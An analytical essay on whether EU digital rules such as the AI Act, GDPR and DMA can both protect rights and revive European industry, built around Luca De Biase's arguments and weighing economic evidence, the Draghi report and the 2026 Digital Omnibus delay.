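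## Whether rules can steer innovation and serve European industry

De Biase tells people to make platforms marginal in their lives, which assumes that they can decide what a technology is for. His general argument for European regulation starts from the same assumption. He then claims that well-made rules guide innovation, that protecting rights and reviving European industry go together, and that other countries follow Europe's lead.

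De Biase addressed this question mostly in his April 2021 article on the proposed AI Act, where he set two tests for the EU's digital laws. One is whether they help revive a European digital industry that was already behind those of the United States and China. The other is whether they protect human rights. He called it a hypothesis that the two aims converge, and he described the laws as a bet that the EU had understood how digital business and technology really develop. He asked whether the EU was right about its rules but never quite answered, writing in his last sentence only that the bet "could be won".

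### Technology without a fixed course

In his Lyon talk on screens, De Biase recalled a 1998 press conference in Paris where John Chambers, then head of the network equipment company Cisco, announced that the internet changes everything. De Biase asked him whether every revolution doesn't bring a counter-revolution, and Chambers said he hadn't thought about it. De Biase concluded that nothing changes everything. He wrote that "consequences do not descend from technologies" but from the cultural models with which people conceive, build and adopt them. In his view, a novelty becomes an innovation only when people adopt it, so the adopters influence what it becomes.

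His book *Apologia del futuro* applies the idea to the future. According to VareseNews' *Luca De Biase a Glocal con "Apologia del futuro"* (2024), De Biase argues against treating the future as single, predetermined and bad, a belief that tends to protect whoever already holds power. He thinks several futures are possible and people have to design them, studying the alternatives before they choose. This matters for regulation because people who complain that Europe is holding back progress assume that progress has one direction. If it has several, a law on AI is one way for a society to choose among them.

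History offers some support. An interview collected by Astrid (2026), an Italian policy foundation, gives the example of movable type, which had very different effects in imperial China and in Reformation Europe. But part of the reason was practical, since a printer needs a few dozen characters for the Latin alphabet and thousands for Chinese, so carved woodblocks often remained cheaper in China.

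AI has practical constraints too. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, whatever the culture of the people who train it, and this favours a few rich companies. De Biase knows the problem. He told the Lyon audience that as a student he had asked the historian Fernand Braudel whether individuals matter in history or long-lasting structures count above all. Braudel feared that structures count a lot. De Biase concluded that people still have the power to explore possibilities and create new ones. That leaves room for law, though the EU can decide how its employers use a hiring tool much more easily than it can decide who builds the underlying model.

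### Rules as a guide

The 2021 article's central claim is that rules guide innovation and do not slow it if they come from a farsighted vision and deep competence. This condition makes the claim plausible but hard to refute, because anyone can say afterwards that a failed law wasn't farsighted enough. The claim is useful only if people can check for competence before the results come in.

Economists have argued over a similar question since Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, proposed that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find cleaner and sometimes cheaper methods. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the research and found fairly clear evidence that such rules lead to more innovation, but much more mixed evidence that they make firms more competitive. A car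 maker that has to cut emissions will probably invent something, but it may still lose sales to a rival that doesn't have to cut them. De Biase needs rules to increase both innovation and competitiveness, because his first test is about industry.

Sileoni and Stagnaro (2024) make the opposing case in *Le sfide delle politiche digitali in Europa*, a collection from the free-market Istituto Bruno Leoni. They begin with a pie chart that Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, kept at the top of his X profile. It showed Europe as the only continent with AI regulation. A researcher replied with the same chart, its colours swapped to show where AI was most developed. Sileoni and Stagnaro ask whether the two facts are connected.

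They argue that rules which prescribe conduct in advance reflect what legislators knew when they wrote them, and that compliance costs keep new competitors out. In their view, the AI Act regulates a sector before it has shown what it can do. They add that the Commission pursued Microsoft without noticing the rise of Apple and Google, then watched the largest technology companies while a firm outside that group brought AI into people's homes. The book's opening pages acknowledge support from Meta. That support is relevant, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

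The two charts prove little, because Europe was behind before it regulated AI. De Biase described the lag in 2021, three years before the Act became law. Sileoni and Stagnaro themselves say that Europe's weakness in disruptive innovation is general and not confined to digital markets. Their point about the limits of legislators' knowledge is stronger, because legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. If the EU was betting that it understood where the technology was going, it was partly wrong within two years.

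### Rights and industry together

De Biase's expectation that rights and industry will benefit together rests on his view of data. In *I dati non sono petrolio. Sono potere. Ma c'è una via europea*, De Biase (2021) rejected the cliché that data are the new oil. Companies extract oil, which is scarce, to sell it, whereas the large platforms accumulate data, which are abundant, to govern markets. Data are therefore a question of power between companies, states and people, and the title refers to a European way of dealing with it.

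His April article describes parts of that approach. The DMA would protect small businesses from the web giants, and two further laws would settle who owns data and ensure that its use served the public. Limiting the giants would both protect citizens and make room for European firms. He expected the AI proposal to help most in manufacturing, agriculture, energy and weather forecasting, where Europe was already strong.

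The GDPR has the longest record of any of these laws, and some of the evidence weighs against De Biase's view. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third.

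The study compares the store before and after the law. It has no control group of unaffected apps, because the GDPR covers any developer who serves Europeans, so other changes to the store could explain some of the fall. The study is still good evidence that the GDPR reduced the variety of apps. But critics can't conclude from it that the GDPR put European companies behind American ones, because a developer in Texas with customers in Milan faces the same rules as one in Turin.

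Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg come closer to testing De Biase's idea in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. They recorded the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for EU visitors, which is good for privacy. But websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising suppliers. For a while, at least, the GDPR strengthened the companies De Biase wanted to restrain.

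A law aimed directly at market power, like the DMA, might do better. The GDPR passed his second test but failed his first.

### Why Europe is behind

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, strengthened the critics' case in September 2024 with his report on European competitiveness. "We are killing our small businesses," he said of digital policy, according to Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024). He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology. In *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, Guinea and Sharma (2025) criticize him for describing overregulation and a weak digital sector without connecting them. They think the two are connected, but a defender of the rules could reply that someone still has to show how strong the connection is.

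Access to capital is a strong competing explanation. Draghi also found that close to 30 per cent of the European start-ups that reached a value of a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. A start-up in Turin that wants to hire in Lyon and sell in Munich has to deal with three sets of employment, tax and company law, even without the AI Act. If it needs €200 million for computing, it will find fewer investors able to provide that much in Europe than in California, and an American fund may ask it to move.

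Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues along these lines in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She blames the unfinished single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and Europe's difficulty in attracting foreign talent. *Rules That Empower*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, likewise points to research on how Europe finances research and development. *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, is more critical of regulation and lists high compliance costs alongside weak private investment in start-ups. These causes can reinforce each other, because a legal bill that a large company barely notices can use up a small one's first round of funding.

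A chapter in *Designing Europe's Future* (Cappelletti, Schulz and Borgne, 2025), a collection from the European liberal party's foundation, estimates that Europe received less than 7 per cent of the world's private AI investment in 2024 and had under 5 per cent of the computing capacity for leading models. The footnote to these figures cites a 2021 paper, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. The chapter also presents AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, as a sign of European promise. But Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014, so AlphaFold better illustrates Europe's problem with capital.

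Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of large models, and Cappelletti and colleagues put its value at close to $10 billion in 2025. The strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mistral lets anyone download many of its models, but these face strong rivals from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Europe therefore has a serious competitor but no leader, and De Biase's first test remains unmet.

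Several Italian commentators accept the rules but doubt they will produce an industry. Epifani (2026), in *Sovranità digitale*, wrote that Europe had confused making rules with controlling the levers of social and economic power. He later praised the AI Act's protections for transparency and high-risk uses, but told Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, Epifani*, that the real problem was the industrial gap with the United States and China. Noci (2026), in *Sovranità digitale e sfida dell'Europa*, considers bringing order to AI necessary but not enough. Ceci (2026), in *L'Ue cerca la sovranità digitale*, writes that Europe is good at research but poor at turning it into products.

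The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that Europe needs an ambitious industrial policy to keep its oversight credible. De Biase's 2021 article is weak on this point because it presents the laws as the way to turn Europe's technological lag into a revival but barely covers who would pay for it.

### Whether other countries follow

EU law can spread abroad in two ways. A company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to run two versions of its service, or a foreign government may copy the law. The GDPR spread in both ways. Brazil's 2018 data protection law follows it closely, with a similar list of legal grounds for using personal data.

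De Biase chose a weaker example when he wrote that other places, "like California itself", had adopted the GDPR. California's privacy law began with Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who collected signatures for a referendum. Legislators passed a version of his proposal in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, so that he would withdraw the referendum. The law lets Californians see and delete their data and tell companies not to sell it. Unlike the GDPR, it usually lets companies collect data without first having a legal ground for doing so. A 2020 ballot measure brought the law closer to the GDPR by adding a right to correct data and creating a privacy agency.

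The GDPR was part of the background to both measures, but California did not adopt it. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021) argue in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that California, more than the EU, has driven privacy legislation in other American states.

The European influence on SB 53, California's AI law, is harder to find. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These duties resemble those in the AI Act's chapter on the most powerful models and its code of practice. But both the Californian and the European rules draw on safety policies that the companies had already written for themselves, and SB 53 followed a broader Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations had appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, while the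 EU uses 10²⁵. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses, so it places no duties on a company for selling hiring software.

South Korea is a better case for De Biase. Its AI law, also in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care and hiring, much as the EU does.

In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, insisted that the Brussels effect was not at risk, as Romano (2025) reported in *Intelligenza artificiale, la Ue difende il suo modello*. Tosi (2025) disagrees and calls the GDPR's success unrepeatable. He may be right about companies, because an AI developer can hold a product back from Europe more easily than a global website can separate out its European visitors. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU because of what it called unpredictable regulation.

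### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Nine months after Virkkunen's interview, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, the central part of the AI Act. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the delay would last up to 16 months, depending on whether the necessary standards and support were ready. Parliament approved the final law in 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Global Compact Network.

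Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Colombo (2026), in *Digital Omnibus*, reports that Parliament also removed overlapping rules for machinery and banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of people.

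Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) explain that the delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of the companies involved. They advise firms to keep mapping and classifying their systems anyway. The original bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

The missing standards were a practical problem because a company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Without one, a firm has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, for example for software that ranks nurses' job applications, without knowing whether the authority will agree. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, cited the missing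 standards to argue for a pause and then a wider review of whether the Act works.

Critics of the Act can therefore present the delay as an admission that the EU legislated too early. The criticism is fair on timing, because legislators set a date for the rules before they knew whether companies would have the means to follow them. De Biase's argument needs that kind of check on competence in advance. The Act's overlap with machine safety law is also awkward, because manufacturing comes first on De Biase's list of European strengths. For example, a factory near Bologna that adds a camera to stop a blade when a hand comes close already has to meet machine safety law.

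La Repubblica's *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* defends the Act, stating in its headline that the law is not to blame if Europe is chasing the United States and China. The high-risk rules have never applied and the gap is older than the Act, so the rules cannot have caused it. They may still have had some effect, since companies hired lawyers and perhaps dropped products while waiting for them to apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that several scholars fear the obligations could slow innovation. But Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) criticises the Commission for cutting rules without rigorously analysing the effects. Other opponents of the cuts suspect foreign pressure, and Promositalia's *AI Act, GDPR and the Digital Omnibus* raises the possibility of "geopolitical surrender".

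Postponement has drawbacks. Sileoni and Stagnaro warned in 2024 that constantly changing rules discourage investment, and a firm that paid to be ready for August 2026 has spent money that a slower rival could save. Postponement also delays De Biase's second test. If faulty software rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant will have the GDPR's rights over automated decisions, but most of the AI Act's protections will come too late to help.

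### Whether his view moved

De Biase does not comment on the Draghi report or the Digital Omnibus in his known articles, interviews or blog posts, so it is unclear whether he sees the delay as a sensible correction or a retreat. According to the publisher, Viola and De Biase still paired the two aims in their 2024 book on the AI Act.

His emphasis seems to have changed. In 2021 he wrote about opportunities for European companies, but by 2025 and 2026 he was writing mostly about platforms that damage democracy and American AI companies that want no limits from elected legislators. These arguments come from his second test, and they would hold even if the rules never produced a European competitor to OpenAI.
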